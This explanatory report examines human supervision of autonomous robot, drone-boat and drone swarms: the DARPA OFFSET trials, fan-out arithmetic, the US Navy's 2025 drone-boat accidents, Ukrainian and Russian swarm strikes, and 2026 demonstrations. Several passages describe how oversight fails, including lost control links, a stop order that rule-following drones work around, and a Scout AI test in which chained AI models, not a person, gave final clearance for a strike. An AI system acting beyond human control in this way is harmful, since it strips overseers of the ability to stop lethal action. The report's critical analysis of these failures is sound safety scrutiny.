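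Not all available robots stayed active. The scenario neutralised robots so quickly that many never got far into the town. On 16 November the number of active robots fell steeply after the first launch and again after the next. Neutralised robots returned home or went to the medic by themselves, so each loss left the commander with one fewer robot to direct until somebody revived it. In combat, a lost robot might need a replacement, leave a gap in the search or fall on someone.

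The commander also had help from other people. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, and other staff changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and restarted the radio network. The drones' "medic" was a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device once enough drones had landed. Another team member told the commander which tactics to issue, and both commanders complained that these conversations added to their work.

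Northrop's team divided the job differently, into the five roles listed in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). An operator, not the "swarm commander", turns the plan into tactics and commands the swarm directly. The operator can ask a "swarm health engineer" to investigate faults or take over individual robots. "One person" in the OFFSET headlines therefore means one person giving the swarm its orders while a crew keeps it running.

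The exercise also left out a hard part of reconnaissance, which is identifying people and objects from camera images. The robots instead read tags and looked up what each one stood for. Real cameras would make errors, and Adams and colleagues expect that checking them could add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because of poor images, limited bandwidth and lost connections. Without usable video, a patrol leader would have had no picture to help decide whether a figure at a window was holding a rifle or a broom.

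The study supports the narrower claim that two expert developers, with a support crew and unambiguous targets, could direct about 80 to 90 small robots on a scouting mission, and that their estimated workload was mostly tolerable. Adams was more careful than the headlines. The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes her as denying that the work is "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

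### Fan-out, and what happens when robots need help together

The number of robots one person can supervise, or fan-out, follows from two quantities. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *I*, is how long the operator then needs to set it right. While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to *N* / *I* others. Counting the first robot as well:

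fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

Suppose each robot can go 120 seconds without help (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The operator can attend to six others in those 120 seconds, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 7. If surprises in the town cut the neglect time to 40 seconds, the fan-out falls to 3, even if each robot still needs only 20 seconds of attention.

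Seven robots is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no spare time. Each robot needs 20 seconds of help every 140 seconds, so seven robots fill all 140. This works only if they need help one at a time, at perfectly even intervals. If all seven need it at once, the second waits 20 seconds, the third 40, and the last two minutes. The average wait across all seven is one minute.

What matters then is how long a robot can wait before something goes wrong. Call this *W*. The last of *n* robots waits (*n* − 1) × *I* seconds, which must not exceed *W*, so the largest number the operator can help in time is:

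*n* = *W* / *I* + 1

The formula no longer includes neglect time. In an emergency that affects the whole group, a robot that normally runs for an hour by itself is no easier to supervise than one that needs attention more often.

| Situation | Time available | Attention per robot | Robots one person can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots need help in turn, calm conditions | 120 s | 20 s | 7 |
| Robots need help in turn, frequent surprises | 40 s | 20 s | 3 |
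| All need help at once, each can wait 40 s | 40 s | 20 s | 3 |
| All need help at once, each can wait 20 s | 20 s | 20 s | 2 |
| All need help at once, none can wait | 0 s | 20 s | 1 |

Group tasking raises fan-out because each interaction covers more robots, which explains how OFFSET got anywhere near 100. By the same arithmetic, 100 robots at 20 seconds of attention each would need a neglect time of 33 minutes, longer than the drones' batteries lasted. If the operator instead directs 20 groups of five, and each group takes no more attention than a single robot, the neglect time needed falls to a little over six minutes.

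But this gain disappears when the commander has to handle individual robots again. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the dispatcher to choose robots. The dispatcher sometimes mixed real and simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew in the launch area, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand.

Network faults also affect many robots at once. The longest overload in the study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the commander was trying to issue orders through a failing radio network. By then the team had launched only two drones that shift, as a test. Later that shift, in the strongest gusts the team had flown in, the commander started the mission plan at 13:31 but received no position data. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling from the sky. Team members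 asked the commander to recall the remaining drones of that model, but the interface could not issue the order until the data returned, and the recall began only at 13:37.

For about six minutes, the commander had the authority to stop the drones but no way to do so. Having fewer robots would not have helped much, since the commander could not have reached even a single falling drone. In another shift, which one commander recalled as "flying blind," the team kept giving orders while the position data lagged by half a minute or more.

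On the last days, the Raytheon and Northrop swarms operated in the town at the same time, with no direct communication between the teams. The Raytheon commanders' display showed Northrop's robots as symbols for allied entities they did not control. DARPA avoided most complications by giving each team its own half of the town, and one commander said they "largely ignored" the other side. The extra position data still slowed the interface. Adams and colleagues suspect that mixing the two swarms would have raised the commanders' workload, but nobody tried it.

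### The British Army's eight drones

Later trials have used far fewer machines. Janes (2021) describes a British trial in which three operators managed 20 drones, about seven each. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that current "swarm" technology is best described as one operator with several platforms. This affects supervision, because an operator who coordinates the machines personally has more to do than one whose machines coordinate themselves.

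The British Army's current test bed has eight drones. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, developed it with two industry teams, one led by the software company Applied Intuition and the other by BlueBear, a subsidiary of Saab. Forces News quotes a minister as saying the first phase finished in April 2026. The minister was answering a question about "land drone swarms", but all the test bed's vehicles fly.

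On 28 April Applied Intuition's team demonstrated eight small quadcopters near Usk in Wales. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that the aim is "one to many", with a single operator supervising several autonomous aircraft. In the demonstration, each drone had its own human pilot as a safety requirement. Guy Hennings Haahr, the company's land systems lead, said that this requirement would not apply in a real operation and that there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm. That may be true of the software, but how many drones one operator can supervise depends on how often they need help and how long they can wait for it. The demonstration could establish either only if somebody recorded when the pilots had to step in.

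Assigning a pilot to each drone is a sensible precaution for an early flight, but it means the demonstration tested the drones' coordination with a safeguard that the finished system is meant to do without. Britain's Military Aviation Authority had already issued its first categorisation for a swarm flown by one operator, for an earlier Army demonstration, according to Defense Advancement's *British Army Conducts Swarming Drone Demonstration*.

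Soldiers have since taken over the test bed. In September 2026 Dstl announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it and planned more for 2026 and 2027. The announcement uses the word "safely" once, where it says that the Army needs to understand how to use swarms "effectively, safely and at scale". It does not report the number of operators, the workload, lost connections, collisions, how often a person had to intervene, or whether the safety pilots were still there.

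In its general account of its autonomy work, Dstl promises that humans will always have "overarching meaningful control" of any AI system. The missing figures would help an outsider judge whether the Army is meeting this policy commitment.

The Army also tested swarms with American and Australian soldiers on Salisbury Plain in 2026. An Australian drone operator, Lance Corporal Kai Smith, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the team used "pretty simple AI software". The drones flew to a location and divided the sector among themselves. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* calls the sharing of data between the three countries' swarms the biggest achievement. Sharing lets a commander see more, but a mistaken label can then come from a drone that the commander doesn't control and can't send back for a second look.

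### The US Army's xTechOverwatch contest

In April 2025 the US Army launched xTechOverwatch, a contest for small businesses and universities building autonomous air and ground systems. According to Dumas (2025), in *Project Tech Overwatch*, the purpose is reconnaissance and overwatch, which means watching over other troops from a good vantage point, ready to support them. The Defense Post reports that the Army received more than 630 submissions and chose 40 finalists. Their systems had to adapt to the terrain, take up overwatch positions and carry out missions "with minimal human intervention".

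The finalists demonstrated their systems in Bryan, Texas, from 27 to 29 October 2025, and the Army picked 20 teams to continue, according to MeriTalk. The event tested hardware in the field, but the published criteria have little to do with supervision. U.S. Army's *Army launches xTechOverwatch competition to advance autonomous capabilities* lists technological capability, maturity and potential contribution. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*, reporting a later award, adds reliability, ease of use and usefulness to the mission under stress. Reliability and ease of use affect safety, but neither list includes safety itself, the number of machines per person, or the time an operator needs to stop one.

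"Minimal human intervention" is an ambiguous goal without such measures. A robot may receive little intervention because it rarely goes wrong, or because it goes wrong without alerting anyone. Both cases appear as a long neglect time in the fan-out formula. To tell them apart, judges would have to count the errors operators missed as well as the times they intervened.

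## The US Navy's drone-boat accidents of 2025

In its 2025 tests off California, the US Navy ran boats and software from competing companies in the same water, whereas DARPA kept its two contractors' swarms apart by giving each its own half of the town. In June a drone boat capsized the vessel towing it, and in July one drone boat ran into another.

The June test was part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones and the software to control them. The programme's main boat was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat built by BlackSea Technologies. BlackSea's rival Saronic makes a similar boat, the Corsair. L3Harris and Anduril had each written software that let GARCs navigate by themselves. L3Harris (2024) described its contribution as a prototype that could command hundreds or thousands of uncrewed craft at once.

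### The towed boat, 23 June

At about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor Marina when one drone boat accelerated past its towboat and capsized it, according to the Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. The drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, because the crews were not supposed to enable it until the boats were well out to sea. On one GARC with L3Harris's software, the mode came on anyway. It required the drone to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, including the boat towing it. The drone raced away, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw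 its captain into the water. Still tethered, the drone turned back and sped towards him. A second captain steered his own boat between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out. He escaped serious injury in the incident, which lasted three minutes.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute, but they controlled their weapon. The towboat captain could not take control of the drone, and the person who could send it commands was standing on the dock.

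The Navy's preliminary finding was that the drone had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Its spokesperson did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault was responsible. Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a message disabling the lock on the autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The investigation's finding, as reported, does not fully explain the accident, because unlocking a mode is different from switching it on. Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow" come on.

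### The collision in July

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter David Jeans revealed the second accident. During a test in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat was Saronic's and the other BlackSea's, but Reuters did not say which had stalled. It reported no injuries.

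The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* reports that two sources confirmed the footage to Reuters, which also matched the terrain and the marking "GARC-096".

The collision is well documented, but for its cause Jeans relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. No one has confirmed whose software was steering the moving boat, whether its sensors had detected the stalled one, or whether anybody tried to stop it. If the officials knew about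 the stall before the impact, as Reuters' sequence of events suggests, they had information that the moving boat's software either lacked or did not use.

### How a boat plans its way around another

A boat that plans its own route repeats four steps, usually many times a minute.

First, the drone boat senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and the positions that other vessels broadcast. This is equivalent to keeping a lookout by sight and sound, which the NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) calls a fundamental rule of the international collision regulations.

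Next, the software predicts where each vessel is going. The simplest method is to assume that everything keeps its present speed and direction. If **r** is the other boat's position relative to one's own and **v** is its relative velocity, the two boats will be closest after a time

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them will then be |**r** + **v***t*|. If that distance is too small, somebody has to move.

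When two motor vessels cross, the right-of-way rules require the one with the other on its right to give way, and the other to hold its course and speed. The vessel giving way must take early and substantial action. Human crews also get this wrong. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald failed to take such action and collided with a container ship, killing seven sailors, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*.

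Finally, the software picks a new route that obeys the rules and leaves enough room, and then it starts again with fresh sensor readings.

Suppose boat A is heading north at 10 metres per second, about 20 knots. Boat B is 300 metres east and 300 metres north of A, heading west at the same speed. The formula gives a closest distance of zero after 30 seconds, which means a collision. B is on A's right, so A has to give way. A turns 45 degrees to the right to pass behind B.

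| Boat A's course | If boat B keeps going | If boat B stalls as A turns |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Collision after 30 seconds | A passes 300 metres away |
| Turns 45 degrees right | A passes about 160 metres from B | Collision after 42 seconds |

Turning to pass behind B is correct under the rules, but it steers A towards water that B has not yet left. If B stalls, A will be pointed straight at it.

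### What breaks the prediction

A stall is harmless if A's software detects it and plans again in time. In this example it has 42 seconds, which should be plenty. In close traffic it may have far less. A can avoid a boat that has stopped in its path only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(replan) + *t*(turn) < distance / speed

If boat A needs 3 seconds to detect that boat B has stopped, 1 second to replan and 3 seconds to turn clear, it needs 7 seconds in total. If B stalls 100 metres ahead, A has 10 seconds at 10 metres per second and misses it, but at 20 metres per second it has only 5 seconds and hits it.

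Detection may be slow because software has to tell a real stop from a noisy reading or a boat that has slowed on a wave. Small drones also sit low in the water and are hard to pick out.

When boats rely on one another's reported positions, a lost or jammed radio link can leave them with outdated information. If boat A received boat B's last report 10 seconds ago, when B was moving at 10 metres per second, B could now be anywhere within 100 metres of the reported position, or further away if it has sped up. A's sensors may still detect B, but A no longer receives B's planned route. A's software also cannot determine from the lost signal whether B will carry on, return home or stop, because that depends on how B's owner set it up.

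Another company's software adds a subtler problem, because two sets of reasonable rules may be incompatible. Suppose boat A's software keeps 80 metres from everything and boat B's requires only 30. B plans to pass A at 50 metres. A turns away to restore its 80 metres, which makes B's prediction wrong, so B turns as well, and A has to respond to that. For A's software, B is an uncontrolled entity, a problem that researchers also study with formal models.

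Shared standards would help. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that when a motorboat hit an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie in 2024, US waters had no industry-wide standard for how visible such vessels had to be or how they should avoid collisions (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*).

The mismatch can also occur within a single boat. If one company builds the boat and another supplies its autonomy software, both parts need the same information about basic matters, such as whether the engine is in neutral and which mode is active. The breakdowns that Reuters' source described occurred between these two parts. If the two parts register different modes, the boat may do something that neither company's engineers would have predicted from their own part.

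### Faults in one boat and failures between boats

A useful way to tell a malfunction from emergent behaviour is to ask whether the problem would occur if the boat were alone on the water. A stalled engine would, so it is a malfunction, and repairing or replacing the boat fixes it.

Boats A and B could each pass every solo trial, because those trials would not test how the two manoeuvre around each other. Engineers would have to change the rules, make the boats exchange their plans, or test the two products together.

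The July collision seems to have involved both. One boat had a fault and stalled, and a second boat did not avoid it. Fixing the cause of the stall would prevent a repeat of that accident, but not a collision with a boat that stopped for another reason, such as a rope around its propeller. The second boat's failure to steer clear is probably more important to explain, but almost no information about it is public.

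The June accident is harder to classify. Autonomy mode came on when it should not have, which was a fault in one boat and its control link. But if the GARC had been alone in open water, it might only have driven around. The rope made the 80-metre rule dangerous, because the drone could not get away from the towboat while tied to it, and every attempt pulled the towboat along. This plausibly explains the drone's swerving but not its run back towards the captain, and Manson says the reasons for that are still unclear.

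### The danger of stopping

Stopping an autonomous boat has its own risks, even though people who worry about autonomous machines often ask for a stop button. Once its engine is off, a vessel keeps sliding forward, loses most of its steering and then drifts with the wind and current. It also becomes an unexpected obstacle for other boats.

In May 2025, weeks before the towing accident, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The motionless boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, although idling was presumably meant as the safe response to a problem. Crews worked overnight until 9 a.m. towing them to shore. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme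 risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected immediately.

The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril, in what appears to be a reference to the same event, said that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, also quotes the company's general defence that it tests constantly and that failures are part of the process. The company argued that exercises joining systems "built on different assumptions" are the right place for problems to surface. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out the risk to the crews who have to tow the boats home at night.

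A stop order sent to a whole group can also cause a collision if it reaches some boats later than others. If boats are travelling in a line at 10 metres per second, 50 metres apart, and one receives the order 5 seconds after the boat ahead, it will travel the length of the gap before it starts to slow. Only its own collision avoidance could then prevent a crash.

A drone boat can be at risk even if it doesn't stop suddenly. The Lake Erie drone, which belonged to the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, was in a mode that returned it to preset points if it drifted more than 150 feet. Its remote pilot was monitoring it passively from shore. The man driving the motorboat never saw the drone, which rose only about a foot above the water. His radar mast was folded down, and he wasn't monitoring his radio or chart display. The NTSB concluded that passive monitoring was not enough in an area full of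 pleasure boats. The driver kept a poor lookout, but a drone that holds its position among other vessels depends on their operators to notice it.

A stop command is still useful. Cutting the engine of the GARC that was racing towards a man in the water would have been much better than letting it run. But the right command depends on where the boat is and what is around it. In traffic it may be safer to slow down, steer to clear water and then stop, while broadcasting a warning to other vessels. An operator can choose between these options only if she can see both the boat and the traffic, and if the boat still accepts her orders, which the boats in May did not.

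### What changed afterwards

After the June accident, the Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and promised extra procedures. Manson reports that the drone boats received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. She also reports that rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. The display addresses a weakness, since a towboat captain needs to know whether the boat behind him can start by itself, but it is unclear whether either device would let him stop the boat after it starts.

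After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Jeans's sources. The unit is the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests. Neither the unit nor L3Harris would discuss the pause, but L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The timing suggests that the pause was connected with the accidents, but it does not establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

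Four people also told Reuters that the Navy's buying office for drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks and might close. The office had problems besides the accidents. A senior Pentagon aide had publicly hinted at changes to its programme in April, before either accident, and the Navy had dismissed its admiral after upholding a complaint against him. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also thought the Navy's uncrewed programmes needed restructuring.

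The boats soon went into wider use. In July 2026 the Navy drove a GARC loaded with explosives into a retired warship during the RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific. Days earlier a Corsair had carried out a real attack at Bandar Abbas in Iran, though not under Navy control, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Sandboxx's *Navy used reconnaissance sea drones to sink 820 foot warship* (2026) reports that the GARCs at RIMPAC ran Lattice, the software from the May 2025 failure. Hitting a stationary hulk is weak evidence that boats from different makers can now avoid one another.

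The Navy is also acquiring larger uncrewed vessels. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* that in September 2026 the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium uncrewed vessels at around $40 million each. Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that a month later one drone boat was on its first deployment.

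Work on common safety rules has gone more slowly. On 27 October 2026, the NTSB recommended in its Lake Erie report that the Coast Guard set nationwide standards for uncrewed vessels, including standards for visibility and collision avoidance, and write them into federal regulations. The Coast Guard had drafted guidance on such vessels in September 2020 and had been working on a further instruction since July 2021, but it had released neither by the time the report was published.

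## Drone groups that carry out a strike after a human order

While the US Navy was testing drone boats off California, Ukrainian troops were already attacking Russian positions with small groups of drones under one operator. An ordinary attack drone in that war has its own pilot, who steers by live video from its camera, which is why soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. Even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. An army short of soldiers would much rather have one person direct several drones.

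### Swarmer and Pasika

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that divides an attack among several drones. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, includes an account of a common mission from a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. One drone scouts and two others carry small bombs. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the software determines which bomber releases its load and when. The officer usually flew three drones and said others had flown as many as eight. Swarmer says it has tested the software with 25 drones.

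The newspaper's wording does not make clear when the operator gives "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is the enemy position. If the operator waits until the scout has found the position, a person has looked at the target and is in the loop. If the operator gives the command in advance, they have approved an attack on whatever the software later finds in the zone. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said "You set the target and the drones do the rest", and the company says that a human ultimately decides whether to fire. Both statements suggest that a person sees the target first, but they come from the seller.

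The officer said that a mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. That is a large saving, but still one person per drone. The phrase "one operator" leaves out the planner and the navigator, just as it left out part of the crew in the OFFSET trials.

Larger groups also strain the radio network. The officer recalled that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded it. If each drone reports separately to every other, three drones send six messages per update, eight send 56 and 25 send 600. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because of network overload.

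RUSI judges that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. The officer's account is consistent with that, since a hundred missions is very few for a country that made more than 1.5 million drones in one year.

The point at which a human decides to attack is clearer in Pasika ("apiary"), made by Sine Engineering of Lviv. Its drones fly themselves to an area the operator has defined and circle there, in radio contact with one another. They attack only after the operator has identified targets and ordered the drones to strike them. The operator can therefore leave the routes to the software and still be in the loop for each attack.

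An operator from Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. A press article reposted on the website MEXC also describes hitting several targets in quick succession as Pasika's main advantage. Neither source gives figures. Drones already circling nearby save time, but the operator still has to identify every target and will have less time to look at each one in a fast assault.

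### Why jamming moves the last stage of an attack onto the drone

A pilot can steer an FPV drone only while radio signals pass between them, and both armies in Ukraine jam those signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The drone's receiver then has to pick out the pilot's signal from the noise. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance it travels, so at the drone

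jammer's signal / operator's signal = (*P*(jammer) / *P*(operator)) × (*d*(operator) / *d*(jammer))²

where *P* is each transmitter's power and *d* its distance from the drone. Suppose both transmit with equal power, the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer 1 kilometre away. The jammer's signal is then 100 times stronger. Hills, aerials and the design of the radio change the figure a great deal, but the geometry always gets worse for the operator as the drone approaches the enemy. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it.

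Navigation is similarly vulnerable because signals from positioning satellites are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest jammer can drown them out. A drone can instead compare its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, which requires no incoming signal.

In the last stage of a strike, the drone can follow a target that a person has picked. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. The operator locks on to an object in the video, and software on board keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the link fails. The study reports about 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025 alone, so this kind of autonomy is already common.

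The Molniya's software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without classifying what it is. If the lock slipped from an army truck to a passing car, the drone would not detect the mistake, and a pilot whose link had failed could not correct it. Lock-on is therefore the last point at which someone is certain to be able to check the target.

Drones in a group can also stay connected to one another when they lose contact with their operator. Lorenz Meier, the head of the American company Auterion, makes this argument for its swarm software, Nemyx, in an article that MEXC reposted. He says a jammer needs relatively little power to cut off an operator many miles away, but far more to separate drones flying close together. This is consistent with the formula, which makes a signal from a drone 50 metres away 400 times stronger than the jamming if the powers are again equal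 and the jammer is still 1 kilometre away. But these links help the operator stop an attack only if at least one drone can still receive her order and pass it on.

### What is known about Russia's V2U

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that flies around until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, says it can search for and select targets by itself. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia first used it in combat in February 2025. By mid-May, the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered V2Us, was reporting 30 to 50 a day.

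If the HUR is right, the V2U was much more autonomous than was normal at the time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine's systems do not usually find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

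Nearly all the public evidence comes from Ukraine, which is under attack and has an interest in portraying the weapon as reckless. Wreckage is good evidence of what equipment a drone carried but much weaker evidence of what its software did in flight.

Early V2Us had a modem for the mobile phone network, so an operator could fly them by hand. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external communications. After launching such a drone, the operator can't control it or call it back, and an enemy has no control link to jam.

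Beskrestnov also described a May 2025 attack on the village of Velykyi Burluk. Seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS cites what seems to be the same attack as evidence that a group of drones left its planned mission and chose new targets together.

Long War Journal more cautiously offers two possible explanations if the targets were civilian and the drones selected them. The software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or its programmers may have decided to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides drive them.

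CSIS's dates also leave open a third possibility, that a person was steering at least one of the seven V2Us in May, since V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems. The attack happened too early to be firm evidence of a weapon choosing civilians by itself.

According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, software can easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because little else looks like them. Civilian cars carrying soldiers would be very difficult to identify unless the drone saw people in uniform get in.

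### How one drone can draw others out of order

The Straits Times describes a possible flaw in how V2Us attack together. The drones' wings have different colours, which set the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. The article reports no case of this happening. CSIS says the idea that the drones recognise one another by their markings is an inference.

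The V2U's actual rules are not public, so the ones below are invented to show how such a failure could work:

1. Take the target that comes after the one taken by the drone ahead.
2. If the drone ahead is lost, take over its target.
3. If the drone ahead is out of sight, treat it as lost.

Suppose four drones approach four targets, and smoke hides the red drone from the orange one for a moment.

| Drone | Planned target | Target after orange loses sight of red |
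|---|---|---|
| Red | First | First |
| Orange | Second | First |
| Yellow | Third | Second |
| Green | Fourth | Third |

Only the orange drone lost sight of anything, but three drones changed target. Two of them now attack the first target, and none attacks the fourth. Every camera works and every drone has followed its rules, so this is emergent behaviour, not a malfunction. An operator who noticed would have to correct three drones at once, the situation in which fan-out shrinks the most.

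The same rules could also let an attack continue after the operator tries to stop it. Suppose a civilian car parks beside the first target and the operator calls off the red drone. The red drone turns back and disappears from the orange drone's view. The orange drone treats it as lost and attacks the first target in its place. To prevent this, a stop order has to cancel the target and reach every drone that might take it over.

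Deleting the third rule would not solve the problem. If each drone waited until it could see the one ahead, shooting down the red drone would leave the other three waiting, because a camera alone cannot distinguish a drone behind smoke from one that has crashed.

According to MEXC, drones running Nemyx exchange their relative positions, current targets and a regular "heartbeat" signal that confirms they are still working. This radio contact could let a drone report that its operator had called it off. But if jamming or a faulty radio stops the heartbeat, the other drones cannot distinguish a drone that was called off from one that was lost, and Nemyx automatically reassigns a lost drone's target. In the accounts of its tests, Auterion has not said how an operator cancels a target for the whole group.

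### Three demonstrations in 2026

People had very different roles in the decision to attack in three tests reported in 2026. A Swedish drone chose a vehicle within limits that people had set. In Florida, one operator directed three armed drones running Nemyx. In California, the start-up Scout AI connected large AI models, like those behind chatbots, to a ground vehicle and explosive drones.

| | ALMA, Sweden | Nemyx, Florida | Scout AI, California |
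|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the area | People, before launch | Not stated; the operator assigned objectives (vendor claim) | Not stated; a person entered a command phrase |
| Who chose the target | Software, by ranking what it found | The operator (vendor claim) | Not stated; software located the truck (vendor claim) |
| Who approved the attack | Nobody separately; a person pressed a button to start the mission | The operator (vendor claim) | Software gave the final clearance; no person intervened in real time (vendor claim) |
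| Who could stop it | A pilot on standby | Not stated | Not stated |
| Was the link live? | Yes, throughout, though the drone did not need it | Live for the operator's orders; not stated for the final approach | Not stated |
| Who vouches for the account | Scaleout, which supplied the AI; BAE Systems' release omits the strike | Auterion, an unnamed defence official and a Pentagon video | Scout AI, through Wired |

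The Swedish test, held in January at a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, used a single drone from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of BAE Systems Bofors, with AI from the Swedish company Scaleout. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The drone is still a demonstrator. It has no procurement orders and has not been used in combat.

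People set the limits of the mission, but nobody had to approve the vehicle as a target. The standby pilot was on the loop in the sense that the pilot could have intervened, but did not. Neither account explains what the pilot could see or how much time the pilot had to object.

Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says the software selects targets according to "mission requirements". If a search finds only a tractor, a bus and a shed, one of them will still rank highest, and the software could attack it unless it has a threshold below which it attacks nothing. The vehicle in the Swedish test was a suitable target, so the test does not show how well the software handles an area without one.

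The Florida test, at Camp Blanding on 8 January, used drones against inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes four drones, one of which led the other three to their targets, while Auterion (2026) counts three. Auterion says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the attacks, while software handled navigation, formation, avoiding conflicts between the drones and the final approach. The defence official did not say, when asked, whether or how the test had used AI.

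It is also unclear who ran the test. According to Auterion's own page, American service members "observed" it, but in the version of the release in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), they "conducted" it. The official told DefenseScoop that special operations troops, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal personnel took part. The difference affects how far the result applies to ordinary units, because a company specialist would probably find the system easier to supervise than a soldier with a few days' training would.

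Scout AI's test had the smallest visible human role. Jacobs relays Wired's account in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. A person entered a command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (numbers set during training) turned it into a plan and passed tasks to smaller models on the ground vehicle and the drones. Those smaller models then issued commands to the driving and flight software. The vehicle drove to its destination and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

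Each additional hand-off between a person's order and the drones' actions is another point where the order can be misunderstood. Suppose each of the three hand-offs (order to plan, plan to smaller models, and smaller models to steering software) preserves the person's intention 98% of the time. If no later step catches an error, the whole chain preserves the intention about 94% of the time. A supervisor who sees only the order and the final explosion cannot tell which step introduced an error.

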